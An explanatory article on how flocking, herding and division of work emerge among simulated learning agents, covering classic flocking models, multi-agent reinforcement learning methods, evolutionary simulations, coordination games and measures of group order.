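# Emergent coordination among learning agents

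## What emergent coordination means

Emergent coordination among learning agents is organised group behaviour, such as flocking, herding or a division of work, that appears in a group of computer programs although nobody wrote it in. The programs may be simulated fish learning to escape a predator, foragers learning to find food, or language models answering one another's messages. The subject lies between the biology of animal groups, the physics of large numbers of moving particles, and machine learning. Simulated schools let biologists rerun the evolution of group behaviour, which they cannot do with real herring. Engineers are interested because AI systems that work well one at a time increasingly run side by side, and their joint behaviour can surprise the people who built them.

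### Agents and how they adapt

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, usually only a small part of the whole scene, and chooses an action. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions. After acting, the agent receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy towards collecting as much reward as possible.

*Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case with simulated fish and a predator. Each fish observes the distance, direction and heading of the predator and of its own nearest neighbours, and chooses only how far to turn. It earns 1 point for every time step it stays alive and loses 1,000 when the predator catches it. Its policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. In multi-agent reinforcement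 learning, several agents learn by reward in a shared environment, so the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers often give all agents of one kind the same network (parameter sharing), so the agents differ only in what they observe.

Simulated evolution changes a policy between generations, whereas learning by reward changes it through trial and error. In *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 fish in a landscape where the food level shifts over time. Each fish inherits three numbers: its basic speed, how sharply it slows down where food is rich, and the distance over which it reacts to neighbours. Its fitness is the average food level it experiences during its life. Fitter fish are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherit the three numbers with small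 random changes, so the population evolves even though no individual fish learns.

Language model agents mostly adapt in a third way, called adaptation in context. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text. Its weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, but the conversation it observes grows and includes messages from other agents. While the weights are fixed, the agent's policy doesn't change. But the policy takes the whole conversation as input, so the agent may act quite differently after reading answers from nine other agents. Developers can also train language models by reward as a group, in which case the models belong with the other reward learners.

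### Flocks written by hand

Programmers had convincing artificial flocks long before anyone trained one. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate birds without scripting the path of each one. Every simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules, in falling order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their velocity, meaning both speed and heading.
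3. Stay close to them, by steering towards the centre of those nearby.

Each rule produces a request for acceleration. The program grants these requests in order of priority until they reach the boid's maximum acceleration, so a boid about to hit an obstacle uses all its acceleration to avoid it. It matters that the boids respond only to nearby flockmates. In an earlier version they steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and the members of a scattered flock all converged on that point at once. With only a local view, the boids formed flocks that merged and split around obstacles much as real ones do. The model shows that a flock needs no leader and no member that sees the whole group. Reynolds conceded that the model's realism was hard to measure objectively, and relied partly on viewers recognising the motion as flocking.

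The physicists Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, cut the recipe down to a single rule. Particles move at constant speed across a square whose opposite edges join up. At every time step each particle takes the average heading of all particles within a distance r, itself included, plus some noise:

θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

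Here θ is the particle's heading, the angle brackets stand for the average over the neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. The average uses the mean sine and mean cosine of the headings because averaging the angles directly can give the wrong direction. For example, two neighbours heading at 1° and 359° are nearly parallel, but the direct average of their headings is 180°.

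To measure order, Vicsek and colleagues added the particles' velocities as vectors and divided the length of the sum by the number of particles times their speed. This gives the group's polarisation, which is close to 0 when the headings are random and 1 when all are parallel. In runs with 300 particles and little noise, a sparse population split into small groups moving in different directions, while a dense one ended up moving in a single direction, although the rule favours no direction. The 1995 paper describes the onset of order as continuous. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work found a first-order transition, which is an abrupt change like water boiling.

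Vicsek's particles don't tend to approach one another, and only the closed square keeps them together. Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* that a group that only aligns soon drifts apart in open space.

In *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002) reintroduced attraction and repulsion. Each individual in their three-dimensional model is surrounded by three nested zones. If another individual enters the innermost zone, it turns away and ignores everything else. Otherwise, it aligns with neighbours in the middle zone and heads towards those in the outer zone, averaging the two directions if it has neighbours in both. Each individual also has a blind spot directly behind it, a limited turning speed and some random error in its steering.

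Couzin and colleagues obtained four types of group by changing only the widths of the zones. With almost no alignment zone, the group is a swarm, which stays compact while its members head in different directions, like a cloud of midges. A somewhat wider alignment zone produces a torus, in which everyone circles an empty middle, as barracuda and tuna sometimes do. As the zone widens further, the group travels in parallel, first loosely and then in rigid formation. Polarisation is low in both the swarm and the torus, so a second measure, the group's rotation about its centre, is needed to tell them apart.

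The transitions also depend on history. When Couzin and colleagues slowly widened the alignment zone, the group went from swarm to torus to parallel motion. When they narrowed it again, the group stayed parallel at first, then collapsed into a swarm without forming a torus. Over part of the range, then, identical individuals following the same rules form different patterns depending on the group's earlier state. Different rules can also produce the same pattern. Based on experiments on golden shiners, a small schooling fish, Hein and colleagues left an alignment rule out of their model, since alignment can arise from attraction and repulsion between moving fish. Parallel motion alone therefore does not show that fish copy each other's headings.

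None of these models explains why an animal would follow such rules. Reynolds lists likely evolutionary reasons for flocking, among them safety from predators, a wider search for food and better chances of mating, but his program includes none of them, so a boid that leaves the flock loses nothing. Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019), in *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, wrote that neither the origin of velocity alignment nor its biological function was known. Researchers can study the question with learning agents by replacing the rule with a payoff and seeing whether the agents learn to follow the rule anyway. If they do, the payoff is enough to produce the behaviour in that simulated world. Showing that it also produced the behaviour in starlings would require evidence from starlings.

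### Where the grouping comes from

In the general sense, a pattern is emergent if it arises from the interaction of parts that do not have it themselves. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a stricter version for engineers. Let F be a test that returns true if behaviour meets a specification and false if it does not, and let π₁ to π_N be the policies of N agents. The group has an emergent property when

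F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

that is, when the verdict on the agents running together differs from the combined verdicts on each agent alone. In one of their test worlds two agents start on either side of a narrow gap, and each has to reach a target on the other side. A policy that finds the shortest route is faultless until a second agent wants the gap too. Altmann and colleagues trace such failures to the translation of a goal for the group into rewards and observations for single agents, in which something gets lost.

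Their definition works where somebody had an intended behaviour in mind. It fits a flock less well, since nobody specified the flock. For learned groups it is more useful to ask where the designers put the grouping in. Emergent coordination is dependence between agents' behaviour that the designers wrote directly into neither the rules nor the reward, and there are roughly four places to look, each leaving more for the agents to discover than the one before it:

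- **The rule.** A Vicsek particle aligns with its neighbours because aligning is its update rule.
- **A reward about neighbours.** Durve and colleagues charged each agent a cost of 1 whenever the number of neighbours within its range fell, and the agents learned to align much as Vicsek's particles do.
- **A reward about survival or food.** Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, took a point from prey on contact with a predator and gave the predator a point, and the prey came to move in dense, aligned flocks.
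- **Nowhere.** Language model agents that nobody trained as a group would belong here if they began to follow the majority in a shared conversation.

Calling coordination "emergent" is clear only if we specify which behaviour emerged. Durve and colleagues rewarded agents for staying together, so the flock's cohesion was not emergent, but its alignment was, because the reward did not include it. In the Vicsek model, agents align with their neighbours by rule, and only the common direction of the whole group emerges. Durve and colleagues regarded keeping one's neighbours as a secondary goal, and asked whether agents would still align if rewarded only for primary goals, such as avoiding predators or finding food. Li and colleagues found that they do when the goal is avoiding predators. The closest result for food is in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera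 and colleagues, 2026), where agents rewarded only for reaching targets still form clusters once they can see far enough. However, the paper does not report the parallel motion that flocking also requires.

An environment can favour grouping even when the reward does not depend directly on neighbours. The fish of Hahn and colleagues learn from survival alone, but their predator picks a target at random when several are close, so the design makes staying near others improve survival. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier evolutionary simulations, which assumed that a predator strikes less effectively the more prey it sees. Limits on what agents can sense can also favour grouping. The foragers of Muñoz-Gil and colleagues cannot see the targets, only other foragers and whether one of them has just found something, so they have nothing to follow except each other. Hein and colleagues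 wrote the attraction between neighbouring fish by hand, and only its range evolved. The results are not trivial, since the agents still had to discover that staying together helped, but the reward formula alone is not enough to judge how much a group discovered.

The word "nowhere" needs the same caution. Language models are trained on a large amount of human writing, in which people agree with one another, defer and take sides. If several such models go along with a majority, they may well have picked up the habit from that writing, even though they weren't trained to do so with a group reward.

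### Cooperation and mere likeness

Coordination means that what one agent does depends on what others do. Cooperation, as evolutionary biologists use the word, means that an individual accepts a loss so that another benefits. Either can occur without the other. An animal that moves to put its neighbours between itself and a predator is coordinating closely with them without helping them (biologists call the resulting group a selfish herd). An agent that leaves half the food for others regardless of what they do is cooperating but not coordinating.

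Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as American drivers do, and the other to the left, as Indian drivers do. Both had the same aim, and neither lost anything by clearing the road. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while the model without this training failed in 2 of 40.

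Researchers use these words loosely. Hammond and colleagues describe even this kind of mismatch as a failure to cooperate. In the foraging study by Muñoz-Gil and colleagues, "cooperative" means only that a target remains available to other agents after one has used it.

Similar behavior is also a poor sign of coordination. People who all open umbrellas when it rains are responding to the rain, and prey that flee the same predator may look like a flock because each is responding to the predator. Li and colleagues therefore removed the predators after training, and the prey still moved in close alignment. The prey are unlikely to have aligned just because they preferred the same compass direction. That was possible in principle, since they all share one network and each observes its own heading, but in the main simulations they formed several flocks with different headings.

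A difference in behaviour can mislead just as easily, since it may look like a division of labour. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes two language model agents trained by reward to play Overcooked, a cooking game. The pair scored well without coordinating. One agent loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also covered every later stage of the work, while the other waited in 72% of its choices, and neither ever handed the other an ingredient. Each agent still delivered soup when it played alone in the same kitchen, which showed that it had learned the whole job. In another of the game's kitchens, Forced Coordination, neither cook can complete a soup alone, so every soup made there requires both of them.

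## How a group of agents learns

The reward for soup alone did not determine whether the two Overcooked agents would share the cooking. What a group learns also depends on how its members pool their experience, where they start, and what they can see and do in the simulated world.

### One training run

Li and colleagues trained 3 predators and 10 prey together, in a way that is fairly typical of the field. Each species has two neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic takes an observation and an action and predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on, counting later rewards for less. Both networks start with random weights, so at first the predators wander about without chasing anything. Training then goes as follows:

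1. The program places all 13 agents at random.
2. Each agent observes its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative position and heading of up to six members of each species within a fixed radius.
3. Its actor chooses how hard to push forward and how sharply to turn. The program adds random noise to both numbers, so that agents also try actions they would not otherwise choose.
4. The agents move and receive their rewards: −1 for a prey touching a predator, +1 for the predator, and for everyone a small charge for pushing and turning.
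5. The program stores each agent's observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer, a memory that all members of a species share.
6. It draws a random batch from that memory and uses it to adjust first the critic, then the actor.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the episode reaches its maximum length. The program then scatters the agents again and starts the next episode with the networks as they now stand.

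After 2,000 episodes, the prey moved in flocks. Once training is over, an agent needs only the actor, which uses only that agent's own observation, so Li and colleagues could put the same actor into 50 prey for their tests.

Nobody knows the correct prediction for the critic in advance. The program therefore builds a target from the reward the agent has just received and the critic's own prediction for the next moment:

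y = r + γQ′(o′, μ′(o′))

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, μ′(o′) is the action the actor would choose there, and Q′ is the predicted reward from that action onwards. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.95, a predator has just touched a prey (r = −1), and the critic predicts a reward of −4 from the next moment on. The target y is then −1 + 0.95 × (−4) = −4.8. If the critic's earlier prediction was −3, the program adjusts the critic's weights to bring the prediction closer to −4.8. More exactly, it reduces the average of (y − Q(o, a))² over the batch.

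The primes on Q′ and μ′ show that the target is computed with slowly updated copies of the two networks. After every update, each weight in a copy moves a small fraction of the way towards the corresponding weight in the current network. If the target were computed with the current networks instead, every correction to the critic would immediately shift the target too.

The actor learns from the critic. For each stored observation, the program works out how the predicted reward would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor's weights θ to shift the action in the better direction:

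∇J ≈ average of ∇θ μ(o) · ∇a Q(o, a), taken at a = μ(o)

J is the expected reward, ∇θ μ(o) is the effect of each weight on the action, and ∇a Q(o, a) is the effect of the action on the predicted reward. Prey can develop a preference for company in this way even if the reward has no term for it. If predators catch prey less often when other prey are close by, the critic comes to predict higher rewards for actions that lead towards neighbours, and the actor's updates turn the prey towards them.

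### A world that changes as others learn

A prey may escape by turning left while the predators still move at random, and then fail with the same turn once they have learned to pursue. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity: the world an agent faces changes although the rules of the simulation do not. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the formal version, in which an agent's expected reward can shift while its own policy stays exactly the same. To see why, take the chance that agent i, after action aᵢ in situation s, ends up in situation s′:

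Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

The sum is over a₋ᵢ, the possible combinations of actions by the other agents. The first factor is the physics of the simulation, which stays fixed. The second is the probability that the other agents take those actions, which changes whenever their policies do. Experience in the replay buffer therefore goes out of date, and the usual proofs that a single agent will converge to a good policy no longer apply.

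Learning from a single attempt is also harder in a group. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) consider N untrained agents that each pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward only if all the choices match. Ten agents match about once in 500 attempts. According to the paper, the chance that one attempt pushes the policies in the right direction is proportional to (0.5)ᴺ, so each extra agent halves it.

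### Separate networks, shared networks and central critics

In independent learning, each agent has its own networks, learns from its own experience, and treats all the others as part of the environment. This arrangement does not protect the agent from non-stationarity, but it can produce teamwork. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 independent learners at two-a-side simulated football, drawing four at random for each match. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 0.47, it could inherit the stronger agent's network and settings, with small random changes to the settings. The players first moved at random, then chased the ball, and finally showed signs of cooperation, without any critic that saw the whole game. They also practised a great deal with varied partners, and the copying spread good policies through the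 population, so independent learning was not the only reason for their success.

With parameter sharing, the agents use one network trained on everyone's experience. *Aquarium* (Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues, 2024) compared this with independent learning in a simulator of the same name, using six prey and one predator that followed a fixed rule. Training lasted 4,000 episodes of 3,000 steps each and was repeated with five random seeds. The predator caught the independently trained prey about five times per episode. Prey that shared a network survived better, but a hand-written rule, "turn directly away from the predator", beat both methods, with less than one capture per episode.

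Under the shared policy in Aquarium, all the prey swam in the same direction. Kölle and colleagues liken this to Reynolds's alignment rule, but the prey may simply share a preferred compass direction. That explanation is unlikely for Li and colleagues' prey, which formed flocks with different headings. Agents that share parameters can easily behave alike without responding to one another, which is a reason to test separately whether each agent's behavior depends on the others'.

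Sharing a policy can hold agents back when they need different skills. In *CocoRNA* (2026), whose agents design different parts of an RNA molecule, a shared policy did slightly worse than separate ones. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one language model role searches for information and another writes the answer. A shared policy was slightly ahead early in training, but separate policies overtook it as the roles specialised. Adding an identity number to each agent's observation partly solves this problem, because a shared network can then behave differently for different agents.

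In the third arrangement, used by Lowe and colleagues, each actor uses only local observations, but its critic receives the observations and actions of all agents during training. The other agents' policies then drop out of the formula above, because physics alone determines what follows from a given set of actions. The agents discard their critics after training, so they can still act on their own observations. Li and colleagues adapted this method but returned to a critic with only local observations, partly because it scales better to large groups and partly because animals don't see the whole scene.

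Using a central critic involves a trade-off and does not always give better results. According to *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a central critic's estimates are less biased by outdated assumptions about the other agents, but each policy's updates are noisier because they average over everything the others might do. In a board game in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), agents whose critic had access to the whole game learned faster and earned more than independent agents. But higher earnings are weak evidence of coordination, as the Overcooked pair showed.

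Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, measured coordination directly. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid, with 200,000 training episodes and 10 seeds. The predators used Q-learning, which has no separate actor. The learner stores a value for each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest value. The central version stored values for all 25 combinations of the two predators' actions, but its predators coordinated no more than independent ones. One reason is that each predator averaged over its partner's possible actions as if the partner chose at random. When both took the best joint action, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on a 5×5 grid, provided the agents never tired.

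That gain disappeared on an 8×8 grid, where the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. The code's default rule for breaking ties between actions of equal value determined which method performed best there. A predator could also catch prey alone in this task, so the result is weak evidence about hunts that require two. Still, it distinguishes learning the value of joint actions from acting on that value together.

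### The phase-structure study

Independent learners can coordinate in one setting and fail in a slightly larger one. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) maps where this happens. In the task, every agent on a square grid has to walk to the same goal. An agent loses 0.005 reward per step and gains 1 on arrival. Yamaguchi varied the grid from 8 to 32 cells per side and the density from one agent per 32 cells to one per 2, for 19 combinations with 2 to 288 agents. Each combination had up to 1,500 training episodes and 50 seeds.

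Two measurements place each combination on the map. The first is the share of test episodes in which all agents reach the goal. The second is a stability index, S = 1 − v/v_max, where v is the variance of the gap between the learning target y and the current prediction, and v_max is the largest variance in any combination. Yamaguchi found three regimes:

- On small, sparse grids the agents coordinate reliably. With 16 agents on a 16×16 grid, their arrival times soon draw together.
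- In a fragile region, coordination forms and collapses repeatedly, as with 18 agents on a 24×24 grid.
- In larger or more crowded worlds the group jams or stays disordered, and success falls to nearly zero, as with 144 agents on the 24×24 grid.

Yamaguchi attributes the fragile region to each agent's effective environment drifting as the others learn, and likens the boundaries to phase transitions in physics. Success clearly falls, but the comparison to physics is less secure. Part of the fall would occur even if agents learned equally well in larger groups, because an episode succeeds only when every agent arrives. If each agent independently arrived 95% of the time, a pair would succeed in 90% of episodes and a group of 144 in fewer than one in 1,000. Yamaguchi also drew the dividing lines at the 60th percentile of the same 19 results, so some combinations would count as successful however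 badly the agents did overall. The account of stability is also inconsistent. In the main text, S falls on larger grids, but according to the appendix, the variance there is small and often nearly flat, which would make S high.

Yamaguchi's "independent" agents all share one network and one replay buffer, and differ only in what they observe and in an identity tag. When Yamaguchi removed the tags in a smaller test, with 25 seeds on the two smallest grids, success became flat across densities and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the drift. The test shows that the tags matter, but identical agents can still all face the same drift, because their shared policy changes during training.

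### Evolution and Projective Simulation

Neuroevolution applies simulated evolution to the weights of neural networks, without a critic or any learning during an agent's life. The researcher can score the agents or leave selection to survival. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) relies on survival and uses no reward. Its agents have to collect water, energy and a building material called biomass, and an agent that has gathered enough can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. The largest runs held more than 60,000 agents, each with its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights.

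In one simulated world, a beach, agents that strayed inland died there and left their biomass behind. Agents with a built-in compass evolved to walk inland, collect it, and return to the water. They did so in every run on grids of 256×256 or larger, but less reliably on smaller ones, where populations often died out first. This behaviour is complex, but it is hardly coordination, since an agent could make the same trip alone. For research on groups, the main lesson is that a small simulation may fail to produce a behaviour because the population dies out before the behaviour can evolve.

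Agents that evolve also face a changing world. An agent's policy stays fixed for life, but its descendants compete against other agents' descendants, and a trait that helped in one generation may stop helping in the next. When selection acts on individual survival, a habit that helps only the group tends to disappear unless the helpers' relatives benefit. Reward learning makes this easier to control, because the designer can reward every agent for the group's result.

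Projective Simulation does this with a much simpler learner than a neural network. López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues (2020), in *Collective defense of honeybee colonies*, used it to model when bees sting. In its basic form, the agent is a table with a weight h for each pairing of a percept (what it senses) with an action. It chooses each action with probability equal to that action's weight divided by the sum of the weights for the current percept. After a round, every weight changes by the same rule:

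h ← h − γ(h − h₀) + gR

R is the reward and h₀ is the starting weight, usually 1. The "glow" g is 1 if the agent used that pairing on the way to the reward and 0 otherwise, so a reward that comes at the end can also reinforce early decisions. Here γ is the forgetting rate, which sets how quickly weights return to their starting value, and is unrelated to the discount in the critic's target.

A bee that smells alarm scent can sting or hold back. Both weights start at 1, so it stings half the time. If it stings and receives a reward of 2, the weight for stinging rises to 3 and the probability to 3/4. If the next round brings no reward and the forgetting rate γ is 0.1, the weight drops to 3 − 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 2.8, and the probability to about 0.74. Researchers can read the whole policy off the table, which is much harder with a neural network, but they must choose a short list of percepts and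 actions beforehand. López-Incera and colleagues treat the rounds of learning as a stand-in for natural selection, not as learning within a bee's lifetime, and forgetting plays part of the role of random genetic change.

### Why learners may settle for less

Even when learning settles down, it may settle on the wrong thing. The stag hunt is a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices. Two hunters choose at the same time between a stag, which takes two to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each receives:

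| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both hunt hare, although both are then worse off. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag yields 4p on average and hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. Two untrained learners that choose at random start with p at one half. Stag then yields 2 on average and hare yields 3, so both shift towards hare. Each learner's shift lowers p for the other, which reduces stag's average yield further, and both end up hunting hare.

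Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe such outcomes in terms of basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning leads to each one. If both hunters' initial beliefs are drawn at random between 0 and 1, both exceed 3/4 in 1 case in 16, and learning then leads to stag. Both fall below 3/4 in 9 cases in 16, and learning then leads to hare. In the remaining 6 cases, the result depends on which hunter changes first. What a pair learns therefore depends on the payoff for failing to coordinate just as much as on the payoff for hunting stag together.

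One remedy is to change what the agents value. If both hunters value the average of the two payoffs instead of their own, a failed stag hunt is worth 1.5 to each of them, and the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8. Agents that start at one half will then hunt stag. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, giving just one of two agents this concern for its partner helped almost as much as giving it to both, though neither guaranteed success. In groups of five agents who all played with one another, even having several such agents sometimes made no difference.

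An agent's attitude to risk also moves the threshold. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) values an uncertain payoff R as (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where E is the average over possible results. A positive β gives extra weight to good results, and as β approaches 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average. For the hunters above, raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.36. The paper proves that sufficiently risk-seeking populations reach the higher-payoff outcome in the long run, whereas populations that use the ordinary average favour the outcome that is safer against an unpredictable partner, which is hare in this game.

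In experiments, whether learning agents coordinate depends on the details of the setup. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), pairs of independent learners played a stag hunt on an 8×8 grid and did not end up hunting stag together in any run. The baseline pairs in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) all did, but with payoffs that put the threshold at one half. A group that fails to coordinate in one simulation may therefore succeed with a different start or a smaller penalty for hunting alone.

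### Simulators and the choices inside them

Most studies use one of a few kinds of simulated world. Particle worlds, which Lowe and colleagues used, are flat, continuous spaces in which agents propel themselves as simple discs. Their small tasks include spreading out over several landmarks and chasing a faster prey. Aquarium adds wrap-around edges, an optional limit on the field of view and optional starvation for predators. Grid worlds run faster but don't allow smooth movement, so they are poorly suited to flocking, in which agents need to make small adjustments to heading and spacing.

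Simulator speed matters because learning takes many steps. The Aquarium experiments ran for 12 million steps per seed. *CAMAR* (2025) reports that one realistic robot simulator runs at about 335 steps per second with 100 agents. At that speed, 12 million steps would take about ten hours. Newer simulators run many copies of a world at once on graphics chips. *Crazyflow* (2026), a drone simulator, handles millions of parallel worlds or thousands of drones in one swarm. Bejjani and colleagues needed about ten hours on a single chip to run 2 million steps of their largest world.

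The worlds also differ in ways that are easy to miss in a summary of results:

| Study | Edges | What an agent can see | After a capture or death | End of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Wrap-around or walls | Up to six of each species, within a radius | Prey stays in place | Fixed number of steps |
| Kölle and colleagues | Wrap-around | Everyone by default; distance, angle and number adjustable | Prey reappears at random | 3,000 steps |
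| Atif and Atif | Walls | Positions of all four agents | Prey stays in play | Two captures or 200 steps |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Bounded map | Own cell, plus a compass or a 7×7 patch in some runs | Body's resources return to the ground | No resets |

On a wrap-around plane, like the square in the Vicsek model, a flock can travel in a straight line forever and a predator can't corner its prey. Walls force a moving group to turn, and Li and colleagues found that walls encourage swirling instead of flocking. Particle worlds often have neither walls nor wrap-around edges, so agents could run away indefinitely. Designers therefore give them landmarks to stay near, which Kölle and colleagues consider a handicap for studying swarms.

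What agents can see limits what they can coordinate on. In Li and colleagues' model, each prey sees at most six neighbours, so none can react to the whole flock. This limit keeps the network's input the same length however large the group becomes, and follows evidence that a bird responds to about six others. Collisions also affect spacing. According to Kölle and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues' simulated fish could overlap, so they did not need to keep apart.

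What happens to caught prey affects how much danger the prey face. If they vanish, the group shrinks during the episode and each survivor faces a higher risk. If they reappear elsewhere, the group keeps its size, but each capture scatters it a little. If they stay in place, they can keep losing points for as long as the predator touches them, but that predator is not chasing other prey in the meantime.

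Episode length limits how long a group has to form. *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) used particle-world episodes of only 25 steps, after which the agents start again. A flock that needs 100 steps to assemble would never appear in such training, however much it would help. Discounting has a similar effect. At γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so agents have almost no reason to form a group whose benefits come that late.

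## How coordination is measured and told apart from look-alikes

To decide whether training has produced a group, researchers measure how close together the agents are and how similarly they move. They must also check that the agents are responding to one another and not just to the same outside influence.

### Measures of direction

Polarisation, the measure Vicsek and colleagues used, is the length of the average heading. If hᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that points where agent i is heading, then for N agents

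P = |h₁ + … + h_N| / N

Random headings give a polarisation near 0 only in large groups, because a few random headings rarely cancel out. The average is about 0.89/√N for N agents, which is 0.28 for 10 agents and 0.13 for 50, so a polarisation of 0.3 in a small group is not evidence of order. Averaging also works for agents that choose between two answers. If the answers count as +1 and −1, the absolute value of their average, |m|, runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

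Rotation distinguishes a group that circles its own centre from a disordered swarm:

M = |r₁ × h₁ + … + r_N × h_N| / N

Here rᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the group's centre towards agent i. In two dimensions, the cross product rᵢ × hᵢ is +1 if the agent is moving anticlockwise around the centre, −1 if clockwise, and 0 if straight in or out.

Both measures average over all agents, so they can miss order in a population that has split into several flocks. Li and colleagues therefore compared each prey only with its nearest neighbour. Their degree of alignment is

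DoA = average of |hⱼ + hₖ| / 2

where k is the nearest neighbour of j, and the average covers all prey and all time steps. If two headings differ by an angle φ, the pair scores cos(φ/2). That is 1 for parallel headings and 0 for opposite ones, but 0.71 for headings at right angles, so the scale is lopsided. When headings are random, φ is equally likely to take any value between −π and π, and the average score is

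(1/2π) ∫ cos(φ/2) dφ = 2/π ≈ 0.64

Li and colleagues' prey began training with an alignment score of about 0.65, which is chance, and rose to about 0.82. That is halfway from chance to perfect alignment, and is the score of two prey whose headings differ by 70°. The 0.82 is an average that includes the start of each episode, when the prey have just been scattered. Once trained prey had formed flocks, they scored about 0.96, the same as two prey whose headings differ by 33°.

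For 50 agents, the three measures give the following values in some simple cases:

| Group | Polarisation | Rotation | Degree of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parallel flock | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| Two equal flocks moving directly apart | 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| A ring circling one way | 0 | 1 | nearly 1 |
| Random headings | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

### Measures of distance

The simplest measure of crowding is the mean nearest-neighbour distance: find the distance from each agent to the closest other agent, and average. Li and colleagues divide it by D, the largest distance possible in their world, and call the result the degree of sparsity:

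DoS = average of |xⱼ − xₖ| / D

where xⱼ and xₖ are the positions of a prey and its nearest neighbour. It fell from 22% to about 19% during training. Whether that is a large change depends on how far apart prey would be by chance.

The Clark–Evans index divides the observed mean nearest-neighbour distance by the distance expected if the same number of agents were scattered at random, which is 1/(2√ρ) for a density of ρ agents per unit area. An index below 1 indicates clustering, and one above 1 means that the agents are more evenly spaced than expected by chance. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues found that the index for their foragers rose above 1 just before the agents could see far enough to form clusters, and then fell below 1.

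Li and colleagues do not report this index, so the following estimate is not from their paper. Ten prey on a 2-by-2 square have a density of 2.5, so random scatter gives a mean nearest-neighbour distance of 1/(2√2.5), or about 0.32. Because the edges of the square join up, two prey can be at most 1 unit apart along each axis, which makes the largest possible distance √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 0.32 by 1.41 gives 22%, so the prey began training no closer together than chance. A fall to 19% gives a Clark–Evans index of about 0.85, which is modest clustering. This result depends on the number of prey but not on the size of the square.

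Li and colleagues also report that the degree of sparsity fell to about 15% in established flocks, but they do not state the number of prey, which is needed to interpret this figure. For the 10 prey used in training, 15% would be an index of 0.67, which is clear clustering. For the 50 prey used in their tests, chance alone gives 10%, so 15% would mean that the prey were unusually spread out.

Nearest-neighbour measures also can't distinguish a flock from a set of pairs. Ten prey swimming as five tight pairs, with the pairs far apart, score as dense and well aligned. Walls raise the expected nearest-neighbour distance above 1/(2√ρ), because an agent beside a wall has no neighbours on the other side, so the random comparison should use the same walls.

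### Information that agents share

Spatial measures describe a pattern, but agents can depend on one another without moving alike. One agent might always do the opposite of another. Mutual information captures any such dependence:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum is over all combinations of values and gives the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose two agents each turn left half the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if the second always copies the first or always does the opposite, and 0 if they turn independently.

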